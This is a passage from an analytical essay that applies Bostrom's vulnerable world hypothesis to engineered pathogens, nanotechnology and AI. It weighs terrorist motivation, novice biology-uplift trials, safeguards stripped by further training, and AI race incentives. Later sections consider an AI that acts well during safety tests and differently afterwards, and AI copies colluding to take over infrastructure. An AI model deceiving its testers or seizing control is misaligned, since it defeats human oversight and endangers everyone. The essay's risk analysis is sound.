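When few people are able to attack, however, halving the residual helps much more than Bostrom's estimate suggests. Suppose 30,000 people can use the technology that needs only one successful attack to cause a catastrophe. If half as many of them are willing, the expected number of attacks over 50 years falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 78 to 53 per cent. If only 300 people can use it, halving the willing fraction cuts the risk almost exactly in half.

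Bostrom writes that when one willing and able person is enough to cause devastation, reducing the number of such people does nothing to prevent it unless the number falls to zero. This is true if many would remain, but not if the expected number is already below one. He recognizes a similar exception in the first years after an invention, when perhaps only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory could use it and screening applicants more closely could make a real difference.

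### How many people would do it

All these calculations depend on the fraction of people who are willing, and "one in a million" is a guess. The best-known evidence that the fraction is above zero is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious organisation. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes how its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that Aum had to bring about the apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. After failing to win election to the Japanese parliament, the group sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a device for causing earthquakes. In 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands.

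Kallenborn and Ackerman also mention RISE, a radical environmental group that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small group of enlightened revolutionaries. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself without hesitation if pressing a button would kill millions of people. But his button was hypothetical, and saying this is much easier than spending years trying to kill that many people.

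Al-Qaeda is a more doubtful case. Bostrom notes that both it and Aum sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. But a group that wants to destroy a city may not want to destroy civilization. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reports that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. A contagious disease could kill the people a group claims to fight for. Al-Qaeda might therefore count in the calculation for easy nukes but not for bio-doom. The fraction of actors willing to attack probably falls as the deaths per attack rise, so the figure used should differ between technologies.

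Righetti, who works at the research organisation GovAI, has made one of the few detailed attempts to estimate what fraction of people would, in a given year, spend at least a month trying to turn a virus into a weapon. Based on past attempts to obtain unconventional weapons, Righetti puts it at about 0.01 per million among people with science degrees. A comparison with plots to assassinate American presidents suggests about 0.1 per million. For the most skilled group, people with doctorates in laboratory biology, Righetti's own estimate is 0.3 per million, with a 90 per cent range from 0.03 to 3.

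The result depends heavily on where in that range the true figure lies, which nobody has measured well. If 30,000 people are able to carry out an attack and one attack is enough to cause a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe over 50 years is about 4 per cent at the bottom of the range, 36 per cent at the central estimate and 99 per cent at the top. Estimates from other methods vary even more. Righetti gets figures as low as 0.00002 per million by counting people with relevant extreme beliefs and asking how often such people turn to violence. Some specialists and experienced forecasters gave answers as high as 100 per million, though Righetti suspects that some misunderstood the question.

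Bostrom's figure is a share of the population, while Righetti's are yearly rates, so they aren't directly comparable. But over 50 years of adult life, a yearly rate of 0.01 to 0.1 per million adds up to between 0.5 and 5 people in a million, a range that includes Bostrom's guess.

Bostrom expects that civilization would probably fall to bio-doom within a few years, but the historical record suggests that "within a few decades" is a safer prediction. Righetti assumes that about twice in the past 30 years, someone with a scientific education would plausibly have tried to cause an epidemic if they had been able to. At that rate, even if every attempt succeeded, the chance of catastrophe would be about 18 per cent within three years and 96 per cent within 50.

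Public records probably miss many attempts, because people give up or the police stop them quietly. The records include about eight American incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intended such an attack. If records for other weapons are this incomplete, a biological catastrophe might not take decades.

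### The objection that willing people are rarely able

The multiplication assumes that willingness and ability are unrelated. Critics can answer that the people who want to destroy the world are usually among the least able to do it. Aum tried several times to make biological weapons and then settled for sarin. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the ambition of such groups has "vastly outweighed their capability", and they consider it extremely unlikely that terrorists will destroy humanity or cause a global collapse of civilization in the near to medium term.

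They also think the need for teamwork provides some protection. Among 8 billion people, a few have almost certainly decided to exterminate humanity out of despair, delusion or a private system of belief. But an attack that takes several people requires a group that agrees on it, and few ideologies could persuade a whole group. My earlier assumption that 8,000 such people would form teams of five was therefore very generous to the attackers.

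People also give up on long projects. Righetti estimates that only about 8 per cent of those who would spend at least a month on a biological attack would continue for a year, which is how long both of Bostrom's "moderately easy" inventions take. The uncertainty in this estimate is large.

These are good reasons to doubt that today's extremists could devastate civilization, but they are weaker as an objection to Bostrom's hypothesis. He is asking what would happen if somebody discovered a method easy enough for incompetent people to use. *Who Should We Fear More* uses a mathematical model to show that when a biological attack requires many steps, the most likely source is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

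Suppose there are 100 amateurs for every expert, and that an amateur has a 50 per cent chance of completing each step of an attack while an expert has a 90 per cent chance. If the attack takes ten steps, a success is more than three times as likely to come from an expert. If it takes two, a success is about 30 times as likely to come from an amateur.

Powerful actors need separate attention. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) gives historical examples of people who might want to kill everyone, but also asks who would bear most responsibility for a global catastrophe. Torres recommends studying such people alongside the powerful actors Luke Kemp calls "Agents of Doom". These actors come under Bostrom's Type-2a, and we can learn little about them from the size of the apocalyptic residual.

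Willingness and ability can also go together. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher. Righetti gives laboratory biologists a higher rate than other people partly because they are more likely to think of such an attack and to expect it to work. Someone might also learn the necessary skills because they want to destroy civilization. Sotos points out that a single qualified person who is certain to act reduces the expected survival time to zero, however peaceful everyone else is. An average for all biologists would not reveal that such a person exists.

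### Studying the residual

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (2025), Ćirković objects that researchers have paid little attention to who belongs to the apocalyptic residual. He warns against treating it as a fixed list of villains and compares it to the richest 1 per cent, whose members change every year. He wants researchers to find out which experiences turn someone into a member (he mainly suspects totalitarianism) and use the findings to reduce the number of members. He argues that this could gain time even if some members remained, because even a Type-1 attack probably takes some minimum number of people working together. He wants to see how much this work can achieve before anybody resorts to mass surveillance.

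The arithmetic supports his proposal more strongly than Bostrom's estimate of 5 or 10 per cent would suggest, at least for technologies that few people can use. Better research could also narrow the range of estimates, which is now so wide that the same invention can look either survivable or almost certainly fatal. But a count made today would cover people who have never had an easy way to destroy a city. Bostrom expects the idea to occur to many more people after the first attack, and terrorism does come in waves. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, half of them by individuals with no connection to a group. Publicity does not always have this effect, however, as the Covid-19 pandemic does not seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to al-Qaeda or the Islamic State.

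## What the test says about engineered pathogens, nanotechnology and AI

Applying Bostrom's definitions to a real field means asking who could use the technology to cause devastation, how many people could do so, and how much harm one use would do. It also means asking whether ordinary motives such as profit or security encourage that use, and whether a defence could arrive in time. The answers indicate whether the danger would come from a few malicious people among many users (Type-1) or from the incentives of powerful actors (Type-2a).

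### Engineered pathogens

Bostrom never ranks the fields, but he returns most often to synthetic biology, the design and construction of genetic material and organisms. It is his main example of a field where a single discovery could let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with readily available materials. He also suggests that governments start with the fields where black balls seem most likely to appear, and nearly all the measures he then lists concern biotechnology.

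One of his reasons is that a disease, unlike a bomb, spreads by itself. Another is that better tools let amateurs do what only well-funded laboratories could do before, and he doubts that the benefits of amateur biohacking, such as glow-in-the-dark house plants, are worth the risk. The danger also increasingly comes from information, which is harder to lock up than virus samples. The United States vets people who handle dangerous pathogens, but someone it rejected could look for a country with laxer rules.

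Pathogens fit Type-1 best because an attacker would usually have little to gain from a pandemic. Bostrom also lists biological weapons among the possible sources of a Type-2a vulnerability. For instance, a state that had secretly vaccinated its own population would have less to fear from releasing a virus.

Nobody knows whether a pathogen as destructive as the one in "moderately easy bio-doom" is possible. Nielsen thinks there is a considerable chance, because each of the most worrying properties already exists in some virus and scientists are gradually getting better at combining them. In the 2000s, researchers also accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice.

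A more extreme possibility is mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the usual molecules. Some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognize them and that they could spread unchecked through many species. Several researchers who had been working towards mirror life publicly abandoned the work and explained the danger in the journal *Science*. In Bostrom's terms, they recognized a possible black ball before drawing it. Their warning still rests on predictions, because nobody has made such an organism.

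People who doubt that amateurs could make a biological weapon often cite tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing a job and find hard to write down. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. They work at SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision or within weeks alone, but would need weeks to months to learn to run a whole procedure in the right order, and years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures.

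Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, which are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022. The claim about skills is the judgement of experienced laboratory scientists, and it does not establish how many of those graduates could complete every step of an attack.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report giving 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, the use of a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The participants received safety training but no teaching, and had to work out for themselves how to complete five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless stand-in. About half the participants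 had only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of the time.

Nine people, or about 6 per cent, completed the three core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12 per cent of the internet-only group to succeed, and 6.6 per cent did. Growing human cells without contaminating them turned out to be fairly easy, though people had expected it to demand a lot of tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet-only group managed it.

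The trial is evidence that lack of practice alone won't stop everybody from making a pandemic virus. Even a 6 per cent success rate is high when the risk is a catastrophe, since 6 per cent of all adults is hundreds of millions of people. But the trial doesn't show that anywhere near that many could make a pandemic virus after 156 hours of practice, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let participants do each task separately. An attacker would have to obtain everything, perhaps despite companies that screen orders for DNA, and then make the steps work together. The trial didn't measure how many people the need for materials and a laboratory would stop.

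Defences of the kind Buterin favours might eventually follow, but Nielsen worries about the delay, because institutions usually take longer to protect a whole society than researchers take to make new discoveries.

Engineered pathogens are therefore the strongest Type-1 candidate. One successful release could cause a catastrophe, the skills to make them are spreading, and defences may be slow. But there is no public evidence that any current method is both easy and destructive enough to be a black ball.

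### Nanotechnology

Atomically precise manufacturing would build objects by placing individual atoms or molecules exactly where the designer wants them. Bostrom lists it among technologies that might create a situation like "safe first strike", along with biological weapons, vast swarms of killer drones and AI, but he doesn't explain how it would do so.

Bostrom comes closer to an explanation elsewhere, when he considers what might make war profitable again. Some international relations scholars believe that conquest is much less profitable in a modern economy than it once was, and that this has helped keep the peace. Bostrom imagines an automated manufacturing technology that makes physical resources more valuable, which would give states a new economic reason to seize them. One could add a military reason. A country whose factories could produce weapons very quickly might gain a decisive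 lead before its rivals noticed, and the rivals might attack early to prevent this.

Both mechanisms are possible, but neither has been quantified. Nobody can yet use the technology in the form that would matter, so the number of potential users is unknown. The harm from one use would depend on what the machines could make, how fast, and from which materials. It is also unclear whether the machines would favour attack or defence, since the same factories could produce shelters, sensors and medical supplies.

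Even classifying nanotechnology as Type-2a depends on a guess about cost. If only rich states could afford the machines, the danger would come from rivalry between governments. If the machines were cheap and could copy themselves, as Joy feared in 2000, individuals might be the greater danger, and nanotechnology would belong under Type-1. So little is known that, for now, the test can only help identify which facts to look for.

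### AI as a tool for attackers

AI could create a Type-1 vulnerability indirectly, by making another technology easier to misuse. It would raise two of the numbers multiplied in the previous section, the number of people able to attack and their chance of success. Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific expertise, but its attacks had limited success. Nielsen worries that artificial superintelligence would greatly increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence".

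METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on written troubleshooting problems in their own specialties.

Beginners can benefit from this ability when all the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares beginners who had AI models with beginners who had only the internet. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The 4.16-fold improvement given in the paper is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. On one coding task, the average score went from 0.17 to 0.78. The exception was a set of long-form virology questions, on which the group with AI did no better.

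The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gave a much weaker result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The models had their safety filters turned off, so refusals don't explain the low completion rate among people with AI. Those people did get further through the intermediate steps, and 69 per cent of them managed to grow cells, against 55 per cent of the others. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

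So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results still make a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, at least for beginners with four hours of training in using them.

Some people concluded from the trial that the main obstacle was hands-on skill and that a chatbot couldn't supply it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations and found another cause. One task included a choice that people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with choosing correctly, but many had requested several options at once, and only 29 went on to use a combination and method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded, compared with 21 per cent of the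 original 56.

Bad advice from the models had therefore caused some of the failures that looked like clumsiness. The 41 per cent figure may be too optimistic, because people who chose correctly were probably also more capable in the laboratory. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes, so a trial with current models could well find a larger effect.

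The effect of a larger uplift on the risk of an attack is harder to estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which AI made beginners five times as successful. They associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The increase is smaller than fivefold, perhaps because an attacker needs more than skill.

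Developers publish their own judgements, usually in a "system card", a report on a model's abilities and safety tests. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. By September 2026 it had judged, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that the underlying model could "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic reached the same two conclusions in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later.

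Outside testers have found a similar plateau. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's model as highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up. With its external filters turned off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request, and the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

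Whether a weapon is known or new matters a great deal for Bostrom's test. Help with a known weapon increases the number of attackers, but governments may already have vaccines or treatments for it. A new pathogen could itself be the black ball. Current AI models seem able to help with known weapons, which is the less dangerous of the two capabilities.

None of these results can be used directly in the multiplication. "Meaningfully help" is not a probability, and a high score on virology questions doesn't show whether someone wants to attack, can get the materials and can avoid arrest. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines the gap between biosecurity test results and an estimate of actual risk. Some newer tests are closer to practical work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model had to carry out as much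 as it could of a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms. If AI could direct automated equipment through a real project, an attacker would need much less manual skill.

Most trials have also focused on beginners, although people with some training have less to learn. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five worrying cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists asked Claude for help with risky biological research. Five cases are too few to show much about how common such requests are, and doing risky research is different from planning an attack. But the cases are a reminder that the people best placed to use an AI model's advice already work in laboratories.

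#### Cyberattack

Anthropic's models have steadily improved on its tests of computer hacking. Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 the strongest models for cyber tasks it had released, and Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost every test. Anthropic then found that Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on all the cyber evaluations it reported. It saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop new kinds of attack. However, in tests without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

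These are comparisons between models. They contain no evidence that hackers could cause deaths or economic collapse on the scale of Bostrom's threshold.

Hacking can be profitable, and Bostrom mentions extortionists who disabled a city's services for ransom. He thinks far more people are willing to hack than would be willing to use a nuclear weapon. The fraction willing is therefore much higher than for pathogens, but each attack has done much less harm. Defenders can also use the same AI models to find and repair weaknesses, and Anthropic sells a security service that runs on Mythos 5.1. On present evidence, AI makes cyberattacks a growing problem but nowhere near a civilizational vulnerability.

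### Why safeguards may not hold

The number of people who can use an AI model for harm depends partly on who can get it without safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, but organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

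Such restrictions also block useful work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August 2026 because they stopped too many harmless requests. It still blocked work in virology and toxicology, where a doctor and an attacker may need to know the same things.

Nielsen argues that this conflict will not go away, because "a deep enough understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use", meaning that it can serve both good and harmful ends. A scientist who understands what makes a treatment safer or more effective often also understands how to make it worse. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to semiconductors and modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons. If Nielsen is right, a developer cannot build a model that understands biology deeply but is useful only for healing.

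Nielsen's main example is Evo 2, the Arc Institute's model of genetic sequences. The developers trained it on roughly 128,000 genomes but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. As they intended, the model rates real human viruses as biologically implausible and is very bad at generating them.

But the developers released the model and its training code openly, so other people can train it further. Nielsen considers it nearly certain that someone could undo the protection by adding the missing kind of data, and the developers warned that further training might get around it. A company might even have a good reason to remove the safeguard, such as curing a disease, since some gene therapies use modified viruses to carry a working gene into a patient's cells.

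Nielsen supports this prediction with an experiment on a different kind of model. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars further training an openly available language model, which made it much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. The experiment dates from 2023, and advice from a chatbot is not the same as a working genetic design. Nielsen reports that specialists disagree sharply about how soon models like Evo 2 will be able to design viruses.

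The general argument also has a gap, because the same understanding can make both help and harm possible without making them equally easy. An attacker has the advantage of being able to tolerate failures, while a drug company has to make a treatment that is safe for nearly everyone. But the company has laboratories, money and legal suppliers. Nielsen accepts that the argument is a rule of thumb, and that whether deeper understanding tends to bring more good or more harm is an empirical question about the universe.

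Under Bostrom's test, AI differs from a single dangerous invention because it is dual use. It could spread existing knowledge to more people and speed up the search for new technologies, including some that might otherwise have taken centuries to find. Nielsen therefore sees superintelligence as hastening a danger that already exists in nature. Faster research will not create an easy means of mass destruction if none exists, but if several do, people may find them before they have built any defence.

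### The AI race

AI could also devastate civilization without any action by the apocalyptic residual. In a note to his paper, Bostrom describes a race to develop superintelligence in which the leading developer must either launch its system before it is safe or give up its lead to a competitor willing to take greater risks. He classes this as Type-2a because a few powerful actors would have incentives to do something that endangers everybody.

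The incentive can exist even for a developer who cares only about avoiding catastrophe. Suppose the leader believes that launching now carries a 10 per cent risk. If everyone waited a year, the risk would fall to 2 per cent, but if the leader waited and a careless rival launched, it would be 20 per cent. Let q be the probability that the rival would launch. The risk from waiting is then:

0.20q + 0.02(1 − q)

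This exceeds 10 per cent whenever q is above about 0.44. A leader who thought the rival had a 50 per cent chance of launching would therefore launch first, even though the risk to everybody would be a fifth as large if both waited.

A 10 per cent risk does not make catastrophe "extremely likely", as the vulnerable world hypothesis requires, but repeated races could raise the total risk to that level. If developers launched 20 systems and each carried an independent 10 per cent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. In reality the risks would be related, because developers would learn from earlier systems, and several safe launches would be some evidence that the danger had been lower than they feared.

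The race also differs from "safe first strike" in that a government that strikes first expects to survive, while a developer that launches a catastrophic AI would probably be among the victims. The incentive to race therefore depends on developers underestimating the danger or believing that a rival would be worse. In September 2026, the heads of competing companies supported a call for a slowdown, as one would expect if they would rather slow down together than alone.

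The risk from a premature launch is the most uncertain quantity, and it depends largely on how likely loss of control is. In 2026, after incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour in its models from "very low" to "low". That is a company's judgement about current systems, and a superintelligent system could be much more dangerous. If developers agreed to wait, studied the system carefully and then launched it wrongly believing it was safe, the disaster would be Type-0 instead.

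AI could give powerful actors a reason to cause devastation even without superintelligence. Bostrom cites research suggesting that advances in AI, drones and remote sensing are already weakening nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals. If one country could find and destroy all of another's nuclear weapons, the imaginary case of "safe first strike" would become real.

Bostrom also considers rulers who might kill much of their own population to keep power or gain resources. At present this would usually provoke revolts and ruin the economy, but AI police and robot workers could prevent both. He adds that the same machines would weaken the motive, since a ruler could stay in power without mass killing and could support the whole population with a smaller share of national income.

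The AI race is a plausible Type-2a vulnerability because the incentives are recognizable and few actors need to be involved. Whether it is one depends on a probability nobody has measured.

| Field | Type | Strongest evidence | Weakest input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | Type-1 | About 6 per cent of beginners completed the core tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues | Whether a sufficiently destructive agent is possible, and how many people could complete a whole attack |
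| Nanotechnology | Possibly Type-2a | Bostrom suggests ways it could encourage war, without measurements | What the technology could do and who could afford it |
| AI help with biology | Type-1, through pathogens | Anthropic judges that its model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon | How much current models help in a real laboratory |
| AI help with cyberattack | Not shown to reach the threshold | Scores on Anthropic's hacking tests keep rising | How much lasting harm attacks could do |
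| AI race | Type-2a | Competing developers have reasons to launch early | The chance that an early launch would be catastrophic |

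## Whether a general test removes the need for an AI exception

Someone who accepts Bostrom's test can replace the AI exception with a general rule of welcoming any technology unless it would devastate civilization by default, meaning with policing and global governance as weak as they are now. AI would call for special caution only while it met that description, and an engineered pathogen that met it would call for the same caution.

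The general rule also applies to proposals that an AI exception would miss. For example, some people hope to keep up with AI by raising human intelligence through genetic engineering or devices that connect brains to computers. Nielsen thinks this would probably increase the danger, because a greater ability to understand and control nature brings greater destructive power, whether the mind is biological or electronic.

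### Loss of control as a special case

Loss of control is one of the main reasons for treating AI differently, so the general test can replace the exception only if it covers that danger. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen argues that it does, describing loss of control as "a special case of too much concentrated destructive power". If a machine has the means to end civilization, people are in danger whether it follows a human's orders or its own goals.

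People who doubt that a machine could escape human control often dismiss the whole risk from AI, because they are used to technology that people ultimately direct. Nielsen mentions the psychologist Steven Pinker, who is otherwise sympathetic to concerns about existential risk but has responded with irritation to a well-known thought experiment about a rogue AI. Someone with Pinker's doubts would still have reason to fear an obedient machine in the hands of a doomsday cult. But Nielsen assumes that superintelligence is possible, so people who consider the concept incoherent can reject the danger from both rogue and obedient machines.

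Nielsen also suspects that much work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend, has increased the overall danger. One alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made chatbots much more polite and contributed to the success of ChatGPT, which helped start a race to build stronger systems. In Nielsen's view, such work makes a rogue machine less likely in the short term, but it also speeds the arrival of powerful systems that people could misuse. Nielsen compares alignment to trying to make matches safe, whereas cities control fire with building materials, alarms and fire engines.

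One of Nielsen's readers replied that developers could align an AI with the principle that it should not develop technologies faster than human institutions can cope with them. A superintelligent system could presumably foresee the dangers, since scientists thought of the nuclear chain reaction before anyone achieved one and have warned about mirror bacteria before anyone has made them. This might work for the systems that followed the principle, but Nielsen expects armies, criminals and rival companies to build others that did not, unless a single organization came to dominate all the rest.

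Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and colleague of Nielsen's, argued that if one AI is going to dominate the world, its goals matter enormously, and people should work on alignment. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be a means to safety, and one that companies already pay for. Nielsen's reply addresses where an extra researcher would do the most good, but it doesn't establish that an obedient superintelligence and a rogue one call for the same response.

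Another reader pointed out that whether people can control superintelligence may not affect whether it is dangerous, but it greatly affects what they should do about it. If people can control it, countries and companies need to coordinate its development, and if not, they may have to stop building it. So although Nielsen is right that loss of control belongs to a larger class of dangers, no single remedy works for all of them.

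### An actor that is not human

Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition includes a large population with a "recognizably human" range of motives. A rogue AI would not belong to that population. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen says that "governance" and "diverse motivations" might not have clear meanings for life forms very different from humans, and the same problem arises with AI. Police can arrest a person and a treaty can bind a government, but it is unclear what policing would mean for a machine that can outthink the people enforcing the rules.

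Loss of control fits most naturally under Bostrom's Type-0, devastation by unforeseen accident. Developers launch a system that they wrongly believe is safe. Bostrom calls Type-0 the limiting case of Type-1, because it takes no ill-intentioned actors. But a Type-0 risk is hidden, and people have discussed the risk from AI openly for years. The Straits Times, in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and says there is no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. Developers who go ahead anyway resemble physicists who know there is a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere.

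Treating loss of control as an accident also leaves out the possibility that an AI could mislead the people testing it. An AI with its own goals might have a reason to behave well during safety tests and differently afterwards, which would make the tests weaker evidence. Physicists studying strange matter don't face this problem, because strange matter has no goals.

An AI race in which developers know about the risk but launch because they fear a rival is a Type-2a vulnerability. This explains why careful people might release a dangerous system. It doesn't cover a developer with no rivals who loses control through overconfidence, and it doesn't address what the machine does after launch. Bostrom argues that stabilizing a Type-2a vulnerability would require strong global governance. An institution with the power to regulate development races could end the competition, but it could also study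 a system for years, misjudge it and approve it. A world that had left the semi-anarchic default condition could therefore still lose control of an AI.

A third possibility is to count the AI itself as a new member of the apocalyptic residual, but its motive fits badly. The residual consists of people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves, whereas the AI in the usual scenario expects to gain. As Nielsen describes it, the machine destroys humanity "not out of malice, but because it's convenient". That makes it closer to a self-interested actor with extraordinary abilities.

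The arithmetic for a population of people also fits AI badly. Suppose a million people can carry out an attack, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of wanting to. The expected number of attackers is one, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Now suppose a company runs a million copies of an AI model, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that training has given the model hostile goals. The expected number of attackers is again one, but because the copies share their goals, there is a one-in-a-million chance that all of them are hostile, and otherwise none are.

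A large human population is very likely to contain an attacker, but nearly everyone else will want to stop that person. A million identical AI systems may contain no attackers, or all of them may attack together. Real systems would probably fall in between, because copies work under different instructions and companies train different models. Still, counting potential attackers, which works well for pathogens, is of little use in estimating the danger from AI. The main unknown is how likely a widely used design is to have hostile goals.

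#### Taking over without a new weapon

One of Nielsen's readers pointed out that a rogue AI might not have to invent anything. Companies could put AI into robots much like today's and let it run more and more of the infrastructure. If all the systems then colluded, they could cut people off from what they need to live.

Nielsen gives reasons to believe that people would hand over this much control. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if an attack killed its leaders. Financial firms let algorithms trade for them, and those algorithms contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. Such systems may also be hard to switch off later, just as platforms like Facebook would be hard to close because societies depend on them and powerful interests would resist.

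This gradual handover resembles a Type-2b vulnerability, in which many people each do something slightly harmful for ordinary reasons. Every company that automated a warehouse or a power station would save money and add a little to the total risk. But the small harms in "worse global warming", Bostrom's example of Type-2b, add up to a catastrophe, whereas automation would lead to one only if the machines used the opportunity it gave them.

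The reader expected Nielsen to answer that the AI is itself the dangerous technology, but thought this would stretch the vulnerable world hypothesis, which usually concerns things people can make with few resources. That is a fair objection to Nielsen's version, which is about cheap and easy recipes for ruin. In a June 2025 postscript, Nielsen conceded that the first superintelligence would probably be far too expensive to count as such a recipe, although cheaper versions would probably follow.

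Bostrom's definition covers any capability that makes devastation extremely likely in the default condition, including one that only a few rich companies could afford. A takeover by ordinary robots could therefore fall under his hypothesis even though it doesn't fully fit any of his types.

### How the threshold changes the answer

Whether AI needs an exception also depends on how much harm counts as devastation. At Bostrom's threshold, the death of 15 per cent of humanity, AI and engineered pathogens could both qualify. If the threshold is extinction, AI may again be a special case, because a hostile AI, unlike a virus, could pursue survivors.

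To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that AI and engineered pathogens each have a 10 per cent chance of devastating civilization this century. The chance that such a catastrophe kills everyone is 1 in 100 for a pathogen and 1 in 2 for AI. Otherwise, it kills 20 per cent of a population of 8 billion.

| Measure | Engineered pathogens | AI | AI compared with pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
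| Chance of devastation | 10% | 10% | Equal |
| Expected deaths | 166 million | 480 million | About 3 times as high |
| Chance of extinction | 0.1% | 5% | 50 times as high |

On these numbers, someone who applied Bostrom's threshold would treat the two fields alike. Someone who counted expected deaths would consider AI about three times as bad. Someone who cared mainly about humanity's survival would put nearly all their effort into AI, which would look very much like an AI exception.

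Someone who prioritizes AI because it could kill everyone would still have a general reason, since anything else that could kill everyone would deserve the same priority. Mirror bacteria might qualify, if they are possible and could spread through the whole biosphere, because they would reach survivors without having to search for them. AI could be the only technology on a list of extinction risks and still not be an exception, because the same criterion would apply to every technology.

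The boundary between devastation and extinction is also uncertain. Nielsen often discusses the two together, partly because a catastrophe with many survivors could lead to war, ecological collapse or infrastructure failure, which might eventually kill the rest. If such effects raised a devastating pathogen's chance of causing extinction from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, AI's chance would be 5 times the pathogen's instead of 50 times.

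AI differs more clearly from other dangerous technologies if the threshold includes permanent damage to humanity's prospects, as it does in Bostrom's existential-risk version. A rogue AI could govern people, which a pathogen cannot, so it could leave most of them alive and still permanently take away their say over the future. A human dictatorship with the right technology might do this too.

### Whether the test is too broad

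A rule that condemned most of science would be worse than an inconsistent exception for AI. Bostrom defines technology very broadly, and one of the black balls he imagines is a "cryptoeconomic" mechanism that would let criminal enterprises grow much larger. Cryptoeconomics, which combines cryptography with financial incentives, is Buterin's own field.

Basic science raises a harder problem, because its applications are so varied. Nielsen asks whether people should have avoided quantum mechanics, and with it much of modern medicine and computing, to prevent nuclear weapons. Nielsen notes that some may say yes, but few techno-optimists would.

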